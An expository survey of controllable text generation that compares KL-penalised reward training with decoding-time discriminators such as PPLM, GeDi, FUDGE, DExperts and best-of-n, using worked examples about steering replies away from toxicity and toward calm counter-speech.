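# Controllable text generation: reinforcement learning versus decoding-time discriminators

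## Two ways to steer a language model, and the target they share

Controllable text generation is the task of making a language model write text that fits its prompt and also has a chosen property, called an attribute. An attribute can be structural (at most five words, exactly two sentences) or stylistic (polite, cheerful, free of insults). Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, name toxicity, sentiment and topic as the most studied problems.

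Some attributes are harder to control because they lie partly outside the text. Counter-speech is a reply to hateful speech that aims to rebut it, support the people under attack, or de-escalate, which means making the rest of the conversation less hostile. Persuasion is a change in what a listener thinks. A common measure is belief shift, the listener's stated agreement with a claim after a conversation minus their stated agreement before it. Unlike a reply's word count, these effects depend on how people react to the reply, so a system that steers toward de-escalation or persuasion has to use a proxy, a measurable score in place of the real outcome.

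A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model defines a distribution over complete replies as well as over next tokens.

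The base model is the language model before any steering, and p(y | x) is the probability that it gives reply y to prompt x. The base model may already be fine-tuned. In the usual pipeline for training on human feedback, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the starting model has already learned from example answers and tends to write fluently and follow instructions.

Steering also needs a way to score text. A discriminator estimates the probability that a text has the attribute, and some discriminators can do this for unfinished texts. A reward model gives a text a numerical score for quality, and developers often train one on people's choices between two replies. A discriminator can serve as a reward model, with the logarithm of its probability as the score.

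There are two ways to steer a language model with a scorer. Reward training changes the model's weights, usually by reinforcement learning, so that its outputs score higher. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged and uses the scorer during generation to reweight the candidates for the next token or to choose among samples.

A simpler method to try first is a plain instruction in the prompt. Ashok and Póczos told Mistral Instruct, an open model that follows instructions, to avoid toxic text, and human raters scored the results 7.86 out of 10. Two guided-decoding methods on the same model scored 7.35 and 7.48, with a stated margin of 0.43. The test used 50 prompts for this task and included no reward-trained competitor, so it is evidence only against guided decoding, and only for attributes that an instruction can name. An instruction can request a reply that calms people down, but it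 adds no information about which replies do, whereas a score fitted to real conversations might.

### The objective and its solution

Let r(x, y) be the reward the scorer gives reply y, and let q(y | x) be the distribution of any steered system. The obvious objective, maximising the average reward under q, puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring reply (or splits it among several, if they tie), as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This happens even with a perfect score and a perfect search, because the objective does not reward variety. Korbak et al. concede that in translation or summarisation one may want only the best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

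The standard remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ], summed over all replies y

KL(q ‖ p) is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when q and p are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if q can produce a reply to which the base model p gives probability zero. Because the average is taken over the replies that q produces, KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) generally differ.

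The penalised objective is then

J(q) = (average of r under q) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where β, a positive number, is the price of moving away from the base model. To find the best q, define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

p∗(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(p∗/p) + β log Z. Put this into J(q), and the terms in log p cancel:

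J(q) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p∗)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p∗ and negative otherwise, so p∗ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on guided decoding, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

The last equation also lets us compare different systems on the same scale. However a system produces its text, its J falls short of the best attainable value by β times its KL divergence from p∗. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* to treat steering as a sampling problem, where a system does well on the objective by drawing replies from a distribution close to p∗.

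### Four replies to one comment

Take a comment claiming that everyone from a neighbouring town is a thief, and suppose that the base model has only four possible replies.

- A: "You are an idiot."
- B: "That is wrong."
- C: "That isn't true of the people I know there."
- D: "You may have been robbed, and I'm sorry, but most people there are honest."

A reward model for calmness scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, the multipliers exp(r) are 1, 2.718, 7.389 and 20.086. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which add up to Z = 3.428. Dividing each product by Z gives the target distribution.

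| Reply | Score | Base model | Target, β = 2 | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.251 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.138 | 0.293 | 0.649 |
| Mean score | | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 2.55 |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.65 |

At β = 1, the mean score rises from 0.75 to 1.76 at a KL of about 0.53 nats, so J is about 1.23. The base model has no KL penalty, so its J is 0.75. Always answering with D, the calmest reply, would earn a reward of 3, but the KL would be log(1/0.05), almost exactly 3 nats, so J would be about 0.004, which is lower than the base model's.

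The tilt multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(1/β) for each extra point of score, whatever the other replies are. The base model is ten times as likely to produce A as D. If D scores three points higher than A and β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of D against A by about 20, which makes D about twice as likely as A. If the base model gave D a probability of zero, that probability would stay zero whatever D scored.

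### Conditioning on an attribute

Someone who has a discriminator and no reward model might state the goal differently: draw a reply from the base model, given that the reply has attribute a. Bayes' rule answers this directly:

p(y | x, a) = p(y | x) · p(a | x, y) / p(a | x)

This is the same as p∗ when r(x, y) = log p(a | x, y) and β = 1. In that case, exp(r/β) equals p(a | x, y), and Z(x) equals p(a | x), the share of base-model replies that have the attribute. Korbak and colleagues derive the general result from this case. They interpret the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and p∗ as the posterior.

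The four replies also fit the pattern. Subtracting the same constant from every score leaves p∗ unchanged, because Z scales to compensate. Subtracting 3 gives scores of −3, −2, −1 and 0, which are the logarithms of 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. A discriminator that gave the replies those probabilities of being calm would define the same target as the reward model. It would estimate that about 17 per cent of the base model's replies are calm.

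On this view, reward training and guided decoding are two ways to approximate the same posterior. Korbak and colleagues match them to the two main families of methods in Bayesian statistics. Reward training corresponds to variational inference, which searches for the weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior, and guided decoding corresponds to sampling. They also point out that choosing p∗ and approximating it are separate decisions, and that either can go wrong alone. For example, a poor measure of calmness gives both methods the same wrong target.

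The simplest sampler is a filter that draws a complete reply from the base model, keeps it with probability p(a | x, y), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The replies it keeps follow p∗ exactly. In the example, the filter needs about six drafts for each reply it keeps, which is tolerable. It can be infeasible for long texts because, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, the work can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the text's length, even when steering at most doubles the probability of any single token.

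### The same target, token by token

A sampler can avoid the waste by steering before the reply is complete. Let s be an unfinished reply, and let V(x, s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the base model might finish it. For a complete reply, V is just exp(r/β). The exact rule for the next token t is

p∗(t | x, s) ∝ p(t | x, s) · V(x, s followed by t)

This follows from summing p∗ over all complete replies that begin with s, which gives the base probability of s times V(x, s), divided by Z. The probability of t after s is the sum for s followed by t, divided by the sum for s. V(x, s) is the same for every candidate t, so normalizing over t removes it. When these probabilities are multiplied over a whole reply, the intermediate values of V cancel in pairs, leaving the base probability of the reply times exp(r/β)/Z.

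Replies A and D both begin with "You", and B and C with "That". We treat the rest of each reply as a single second step. The base model starts with "You" 55 per cent of the time. After "You", it finishes with the insult (A) ten times out of eleven and with the calm sentence (D) once, so V is (10 × 1 + 1 × 20.086)/11, or 2.735. After "That", V is 4.275. Multiplying 0.55 by 2.735 and 0.45 by 4.275 and rescaling gives "You" a probability of 0.439. At the second step, after "You", the same rule gives D a probability of 0.668. Multiplying 0.439 by 0.668 gives D an overall probability of 0.293, which matches the table.

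When the score is the log probability of an attribute and β = 1, V is the probability that the finished reply will have the attribute, given its beginning. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a special case of a rule for any non-negative score on full texts. A discriminator for unfinished text is a natural tool for guided decoding because its output is the multiplier used in that rule.

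With a general reward, the exact rule takes exponentials first and then averages. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, reverse this order by estimating the expected reward of an unfinished reply and then taking its exponential. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, object that decoders built on expected reward do not in general reach p∗. The disagreement is partly about which objective to solve. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective with a separate penalty at each token, and they acknowledge that this formulation is more restrictive than the one for whole replies.

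In the four-reply example, the expected reward after "You" is only 0.27 because the insult is so likely. The rule of Mudgal and colleagues therefore starts with "You" 30 per cent of the time instead of 44, and reply D has a probability of 0.199 instead of 0.293. The overall loss is modest, with J falling from 1.23 to 1.19, and comes mainly from openings that usually lead to bad replies but occasionally to very good ones.

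Reward training never has to compute V explicitly, because it builds the correction into the model's weights. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states that the logarithms of the ratios between the ideally trained model's token probabilities and the base model's add up, over a reply, to exactly r/β − log Z. For reply D, the ratio is slightly below one at "You" and about 7.3 for the rest of the reply. The logarithms add up to 1.77, which is 3 − log 3.428. Guided decoding has to supply the same factors from outside the model by estimating V at every step.

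### Why the results still differ

If training were perfect and V were known, the two methods would produce any given text with the same probability, but neither condition holds in practice.

Training can only produce distributions that the network can represent, and p∗ may not be one of them. In that case, the result depends on the direction of the divergence. Penalised reward training minimises KL(q ‖ p∗), which is an average over the trained model's own outputs. It therefore rises sharply when the model produces text that the target excludes, but comparatively little when the model leaves out much of what the target includes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in bigram models, tiny language models in which each token depends only on the one before. At β = 0.02, over eight random base models, training made 99.6 per cent of the output valid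 on average. Yet the result lay at a total variation distance of 0.70 from the target distribution, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Another bigram model, which the same network could represent, had a distance of 0.36.

The bigram model that best covered the target, as measured by the opposite KL divergence, produced valid text only 43 per cent of the time. Training had made the text valid more often but less varied. A bigram model is an extreme case of too little capacity, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect carries over to large networks.

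The target itself does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two independent draws give the same reply, and separates the effect of the objective from the effect of imperfect fitting. Under suitable conditions, more data can remove the effect of imperfect fitting, but not that of the objective. Among the four replies, the chance of a repeat is 0.37 for the base model, 0.27 for the target at β = 1 and 0.50 for the target at β = 0.5. The mild tilt at β = 1 therefore increases variety, while the stronger tilt at β = 0.5 reduces it. If a trained model produces a narrow range of outputs, that alone does not show whether the objective or imperfect fitting is the cause.

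Guided decoding has a different weakness, which is that small errors in estimating V can accumulate. Computing V exactly would mean summing over every possible ending, so developers train a model to estimate it, commonly by having the base model finish many partial replies and scoring the results. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with three letters, a, b and c, in which the base model picks uniformly and the target forbids c. The correct sampler chooses a and b equally often. If the estimate of V is 10 per cent too high whenever the latest letter is a, the probability of choosing a rises only from 50 to 52.4 per cent, but over 400 letters the expected number of a's rises from 200 to about 210, roughly one standard deviation. In general, the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length, until the two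 distributions barely overlap.

In their second case, an estimate of V that lags one token behind gives every candidate for the next token the same multiplier, so the output is the same as the base model's. Errors do not always accumulate, though. If the estimate is the exact V of a slightly different score, the sampler samples exactly from that score's target, and the final error stays as small as the error in the estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that a sampler that sometimes backtracks by deleting tokens can prevent the accumulation for a broad class of errors.

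Reward training adds computation once, before the model is used, while guided decoding adds it to every reply. After reward training, the model needs no extra computation to generate text, but a new attribute or a new β usually means training again. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) counts this retraining as a major drawback, along with the risk to the model's general fluency and diversity. In guided decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' token-by-token reweighting calls the scorer once per token, but the operator can adjust the strength of the steering, or combine several rewards, without changing the base model.

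The scorer can be much smaller than the model it guides. Zhou and colleagues steer a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter scorer. Their scorer learns the full distribution of future rewards rather than just the average, so it works for a range of β values. An operator who needs one fixed attribute across millions of replies has reason to train the model itself, but an operator still deciding what counts as a calm reply would have to retrain it each time the definition changed.

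## Discriminators that reweight each next token

Practical decoders follow the exact token-by-token rule but use an estimate of V, the probability that the finished reply will have the attribute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form, which adds a weighted score to the base model's log probability for each candidate token. The score is for the text up to and including that token, and the operator sets its weight, w. When the score is the logarithm of an attribute probability, the rule multiplies the base probability by the attribute probability raised to the power w, then rescales the results to sum to one.

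Suppose the next token of a reply can be "understand", "stupid" or "the", with base probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. A discriminator estimates that the finished reply will be calm with probability 0.9 after "understand", 0.1 after "stupid" and 0.5 after "the". With an exponent of w = 1, multiplying each base probability by the discriminator's estimate gives 0.18, 0.03 and 0.25. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.46, gives the new distribution. At w = 3, the multipliers are the cubes of the estimates, 0.729, 0.001 and 0.125.

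| | w = 0 (base model) | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "understand" | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| "stupid" | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| "the" | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Mean probability of a calm reply | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity under the base model | 2.80 | 2.96 | 3.80 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and is calculated as e raised to the average negative log probability of the tokens. Researchers use it as a rough measure of fluency, with lower perplexity suggesting more fluent text. In the example, raising w from 0 to 1 increases the chance of a calm reply by 17 percentage points and perplexity by 0.16. Raising w from 1 to 3 adds only 15 more points and increases perplexity by 0.84. It also nearly halves the probability of "the", even though the word isn't hostile.

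### Five methods, 2019 to 2023

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which keeps the base model's weights fixed and steers text by changing its hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than by scoring each candidate token. Its discriminator is either a list of topic words or a single trained layer that reads the hidden states and has about 1,000 parameters per attribute. At each step, the program runs the base model, scores the attribute, and works backwards to find the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would most increase the score. It shifts the stored states of the earlier tokens in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and then recomputes the next-token distribution.

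Without constraints, this procedure soon produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier. To prevent this, Dathathri and colleagues include a KL penalty in the gradient and blend the steered distribution with the original one before sampling. The method is also slow. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed it at 3.1 seconds per token on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that takes 0.06 seconds per token on its own.

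An ordinary classifier could leave the hidden states alone and score each candidate token, but it would have to read the text once for every token in a vocabulary of 20,000 or more. GeDi (short for generative discriminator) avoids this by using a class-conditional language model. Developers train this model on labelled texts with the label placed in front, so that it learns to predict tokens given the label. The program runs it twice over the unfinished reply s, once with the wanted label a and once with the opposite label ā. The two runs give probabilities for every possible next token t, and Bayes' rule converts them into attribute probabilities (leaving out the prompt x):

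P(a | s, t) = P(a) · P(s, t | a) / [P(a) · P(s, t | a) + P(ā) · P(s, t | ā)]

new p(t | s) ∝ p(t | s) · P(a | s, t)^ω

Here ω is the weight, set above 1. Comparing the two runs also cancels out biases from the training data that appear under both labels. For example, a model trained on film reviews makes words like "cinematic" more likely whether the label is positive or negative. Krause and colleagues found that such a model tended to turn any prompt into a film review when it generated text directly, but as a discriminator it could control the tone of other kinds of text, including continuations of book chapter openings.

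Krause and colleagues adjust the formula by raising the probabilities of the text to the power α/n, where n is the text's length so far and α is a learned constant. Without a correction like this, the evidence from a long text can push P(a | s, t) so close to 0 or 1 that another token hardly changes it. The correction makes steering more robust, but the adjusted formula no longer follows Bayes' rule exactly.

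In *FUDGE*, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, Yang and Klein (2021) returned to an ordinary classifier and cut the cost by making it small and scoring only the base model's 200 most likely tokens:

new p(t | s) ∝ p(t | s) · B(a | s, t)

The classifier B estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute. In one test, FUDGE had to complete rhyming couplets with a second line of exactly ten syllables. One first line ended in "I fear", and FUDGE had written seven syllables of the second. "Clear" would have rhymed but ended the line too early, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. On the opening lines of 154 Shakespeare couplets, 44 per cent of FUDGE's completions passed an automatic check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending, while none from PPLM or the unsteered base model did. Only 45 per cent of Shakespeare's own lines passed, because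 the checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, uses no classifier. It combines the base model with two smaller or equally large language models, an expert P⁺ fine-tuned on text with the attribute and an anti-expert P⁻ fine-tuned on text without it:

new p(t | s) ∝ p(t | s) · [P⁺(t | s) / P⁻(t | s)]^α

Language models compute logits, which are unnormalized log probabilities, so the program only has to add α times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits to the base model's logits. It first removes tokens to which the base model assigns very low probability, so the correction cannot bring them back. The ratio of the expert's to the anti-expert's probabilities can indicate hostility before any hostile word appears. For example, after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert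 gives more weight to "her" than to "his", although both words are harmless on their own.

The same weight has different effects in GeDi and DExperts, although the methods look similar. At α = 1, DExperts multiplies each token's probability by P⁺/P⁻, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the odds of the attribute after token t. GeDi and FUDGE multiply by the attribute's probability instead. In the example, the odds are 9, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying by these odds gives "understand" a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.39 when multiplying by the probabilities. DExperts at α = 1 therefore steers harder than conditioning on the attribute requires.

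In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a reward model to score text between 0 and 1, which lets it learn from graded labels as well as yes-or-no ones. The method takes the k most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and multiplies each base probability by exp(w × score). If one token scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to that token are multiplied by 2.7 at w = 10 and by about 22,000 at w = 100.

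The reward model is unidirectional, so its internal state for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Adding a token leaves the earlier states unchanged, so the program can store them and process only the new token for each of the k candidates. Over m steps, the work grows as k times m instead of k times m squared.

### Judging a sentence by its ending

A discriminator for guided decoding has to judge unfinished texts, but labels normally apply to finished ones. Yang and Klein create the training data by giving every beginning of a text the label of the whole text. For example, a calm reply to the comment about the neighbouring town might be "You called them stupid thieves, and the people I know there are neither." Its beginnings, such as "You", "You called" and "You called them stupid", all become training examples labelled calm. A hostile reply, "You called them stupid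 thieves, and that was generous", produces some of the same beginnings with the opposite label.

Neither label is correct for "You called them stupid" on its own. Over many texts, however, the conflicting labels average out, and a classifier that fits its data well learns the proportion of calm endings. This proportion is the V that the exact rule needs, provided that the training texts end the way the base model's replies would.

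When the discriminator's training texts continue differently from the base model's, it can suppress a good reply before the reply reaches its point. As an invented example, suppose that only 10 per cent of the training forum comments that begin by repeating an insult end calmly, whereas a base model fine-tuned on counter-speech would go on to rebut the insult 80 per cent of the time. The discriminator then gives this opening an eighth of the multiplier it should get. This mismatch can arise whenever the discriminator is trained on text from a source other than the base model. For the couplets, Yang and Klein avoided it by training on ten million texts generated by the base model. Deng and Raffel trained their toxicity scorer on two million human comments, which may continue differently from the base model's text.

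Labels on finished texts can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity or was written by members of racial minorities. A discriminator trained on such labels could penalise counter-speech because it often has to name the group it defends.

GeDi doesn't need prefix labels, because P(s | a) already measures how often texts with label a begin with s. However, it also depends on its training data, since a class-conditional model trained on forum comments learns how forum comments continue.

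Estimates usually become more reliable as the text grows. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored unfinished replies to 50 prompts with a reward model built for complete replies, and found that the correlation with the final score rose steadily as the reply got longer. The sample is small and drawn from general assistant conversations, so it is weak evidence about replies that quote an insult to reject it. Deng and Raffel's training loss also favours later positions, because it weights each error by its place in the text. In a 20-token text, the last token gets 9.5 per cent of the total weight and the first gets 0.5 per cent. For counter-speech, *COUNTERGEDI* (Saha, Singh and colleagues, 2022) lets the base model write the first ten tokens unsteered, so that the discriminators have some text to score.

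A decoder that starts steering late has better estimates but fewer good endings left, because the opening often determines what kind of reply follows.

### Control against fluency

In DExperts' main test, Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Steering GPT-2 Large at α = 2 reduced this share from 52 to 13 per cent, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. GeDi reached 22 per cent with a perplexity of 60. People who compared single continuations rated DExperts as fluent as the base model, but they chose DExperts as the less toxic of the two only 10 percentage points more often than they chose the base model. The gap looks larger on the automatic measure partly because a single toxic continuation in 25 counts against a system.

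Deng and Raffel varied the weight on the same base model, with k = 20:

| Weight w | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs (share of text length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |

Most of the gain in control comes before the main loss of fluency, as in the three-token example. Past w = 100, removing the last few toxic continuations greatly reduces fluency. The perplexities in this table can be compared with one another, but comparisons with other methods are less reliable. Deng and Raffel list a perplexity of 11.3 for the unsteered model, where Liu and colleagues had measured 25.5, yet Deng and Raffel reuse the earlier paper's figures for GeDi and DExperts. Toxicity scores from different years are also hard to compare, because they come from Perspective API,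 a commercial classifier that changes over time. With unsteered GPT-2 Large, it flagged a toxic continuation for 52 per cent of prompts in 2021 but only 26 per cent in 2023.

A low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing. Yang and Klein tested a crude method that adds a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. Its perplexity was 33.8, lower than the base model's 37.1, but people rated its fluency 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the base model. The method often repeated the listed words, and repetition is easy for a language model to predict.

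In theory, the best weight is 1 if the goal is to condition on the attribute and the discriminator is exact. Yang and Klein use this value because any other departs from Bayes' rule. If a finished text either has the attribute or lacks it, its attribute probability is 1 or 0, and cubing that probability doesn't change it. The target is then the same at w = 3 as at w = 1, but the token-by-token rule at w = 3 overshoots it by avoiding openings that only might lead to text without the attribute. Krause and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, chose larger weights because these worked better in their tests. A larger weight can partly compensate for an underconfident discriminator, but it also amplifies the errors of an inaccurate one.

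Steering away from the wrong attribute can also fail to produce the right one. Liu and colleagues took prompts that the base model always continued negatively and tried to steer it toward positive text. With both an expert that models positive text and an anti-expert that penalises negative text, 36 per cent of the continuations were positive. With the anti-expert alone, 4 per cent were. A model of hostile replies is therefore unlikely to be enough for de-escalation, although it would help to remove insults.

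### Cost, access and vocabulary

Deng and Raffel estimated the arithmetic needed per token, relative to generating without steering. The discriminators are the same size in both columns, so their share of the computation shrinks as the base model grows. PPLM's relative overhead doesn't shrink this way because PPLM runs the base model repeatedly.

| Method | Extra work at each step | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) | LLaMA 65B (65 billion parameters) |
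|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Forward and backward passes through the base model | 4.0× | 4.00× |
| GeDi | Two passes through a class-conditional model | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | One pass each through expert and anti-expert | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, k = 20 | Twenty one-token passes through a small reward model | 3.4× | 1.03× |

The figure for PPLM assumes one update per token. Each update takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the 3 to 10 updates that Dathathri and colleagues use would require 10 to 31 times the base computation. The estimate for Reward-Augmented Decoding leaves out memory, and Deng and Raffel acknowledge that storing and copying the states of k candidates slows generation. Their table omits FUDGE, but Yang and Klein report that it generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

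PPLM needs access to the base model's internals, but the other four methods need only its token probabilities. Even a partial list of these can be enough. Liu and colleagues reduced the share of GPT-3 prompts with a toxic continuation from 52 to 11 per cent, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens. None of the five methods works with an interface that returns only finished text, though an operator could still generate several replies and choose among them.

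The discriminator should also divide text into the same tokens as the base model. GeDi and DExperts combine probabilities token by token, so every token in one vocabulary needs a counterpart in the other. A reward model that takes text as input can convert it to its own tokens first, but a candidate token from the base model may then end partway through one of the reward model's tokens. When Deng and Raffel used a GPT-2 reward model to steer LLaMA 65B at w = 100, 8.1 per cent of prompts still produced a toxic continuation, compared with 0.5 per cent for GPT-2 Large. They suspect that the token mismatch distorted the scores, and recommend a small model from the base model's family as the scorer.

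### Reward models built for the next token

By 2024, developers had many reward models trained on people's choices between complete replies, and some used these models directly to score unfinished replies during generation. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may give arbitrary scores to partial replies, because the usual training loss only requires the complete preferred reply to score higher than the complete rejected one. Developers can instead complete the reply for every candidate token and score the results, but this multiplies the computation needed for generation.

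The paper's remedy is close to FUDGE's. It trains on the beginnings of replies and gives each one the "preferred" or "rejected" label of its complete reply. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) adds a filter that uses a second reward model as a reference and removes pairs of beginnings that fail a consistency check, which should discard some of the misleading labels. Such a filter could also discard the quoted insult if the reference model scores the opening as hostile before the rebuttal appears.

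*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead gives an unfinished text the score of its best possible ending. This works for finding the single highest-scoring reply, but it is a poor substitute for V. In the earlier example with four replies, "You" can lead to the calmest reply, D, but the base model usually continues it with the insult, A. At β = 1, scoring by the best ending would start the reply with "You" 77 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent under the target.

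The approach of Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, is an autoregressive reward model, which has the form of a language model and scores a reply by adding up its own log probabilities for the tokens. It learns from the same pairs of complete replies as an ordinary reward model, but one pass returns a score for every candidate token. Writing π for its probabilities, the decoding rule is

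new p(t | s) ∝ p(t | s) · π(t | s)^(1/β)

GenARM works like DExperts with an expert and no anti-expert, except that its expert learns from comparisons between replies instead of imitating good text. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a scorer of the same size. Transfer-Q, which generates short continuations for ten candidates at each step, took 130.5 seconds. Another decoder, ARGS, applies a reward model built for complete replies to partial text. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's replies 65 per cent of the time and ARGS's 26 per cent. ARGS also tended to produce gibberish as replies grew longer.

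Xu and colleagues prove that scores of this form can represent any reward on complete replies, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof doesn't establish that the token-by-token rule samples from p∗ after ordinary training, and the four replies show why. Suppose that π fits their scores perfectly, giving each reply a probability proportional to exp(r). Then π gives "You" a high probability because D scores so well, regardless of how rarely the base model writes D. At β = 1, the rule starts with "You" 72 per cent of the time. It produces D with probability 0.48 instead of 0.29, but also the insult with probability 0.24 instead of 0.15. J is 1.07, compared with 1.23 for the target and 0.75 for the base model.

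Value-guided decoders, such as Mudgal and colleagues' method and Zhou and colleagues' *Q♯*, avoid this error by learning from endings that the base model itself produces. However, they require training a separate value function, as Xu and colleagues point out for earlier methods of this kind, whereas an autoregressive reward model needs only the preference data.

### Combining several discriminators

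To steer toward several attributes, the decoder multiplies their corrections, or equivalently adds their log probabilities. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and combined them only during generation. Multiplying the corrections follows Bayes' rule when the attributes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the text so far, one attribute doesn't help predict another.

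Politeness and low toxicity overlap, so multiplying their probabilities counts some of the evidence twice. Using two identical discriminators, for example, is the same as using one at w = 2. Smaller weights limit this double counting. Saha and colleagues' counter-speech system uses a weight of 1 for a single attribute, 0.5 each for two, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for three.

GenARM handles several rewards in the same way, with one autoregressive reward model per attribute and an adjustable exponent for each, but the operator has to run every reward model at every step. *PARM* (2025) replaces these with a single preference-aware reward model. *UniARM* (2026) describes GenARM as mixing the outputs of separate models, and PARM as mixing sets of parameters inside one model according to the chosen preferences. UniARM continues this move toward a single model.

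The operator still has to choose the weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* replaces manual tuning with a calibration step when there is one reward and one cost, such as helpfulness and harm. The method sets the trade-off between them to satisfy a safety constraint, then passes the combined score to the operator's chosen decoding method.

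## Scoring several replies and keeping the best

Best-of-n samples n replies to the same prompt from the base model, scores each complete reply, and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't need the base model's token probabilities or a scorer for unfinished text. The scorer can be an ordinary reward model trained on complete replies, or a language model prompted to judge them.

The method needs only samples and a score, so it works even when the operator can reach the model only through an interface. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer using customer feedback to improve another company's in-car assistant. Some counter-speech systems also select one of several generated replies, and some persuasion experiments choose among 12 or more.

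The main drawback is that generating n replies takes about n times as much computation as generating one. The user also has to wait until every reply is complete. In their work on a mental-health chatbot, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) ruled the method out for live voice conversations for this reason.

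### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draft scores no higher than reply y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n drafts score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two different replies have the same score, the probability that best-of-n returns y is therefore

P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. For the four replies A to D, F is 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 1. The fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.4096, 0.8145 and 1, so best-of-4 returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19.

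| n | Mean score | Actual KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 |

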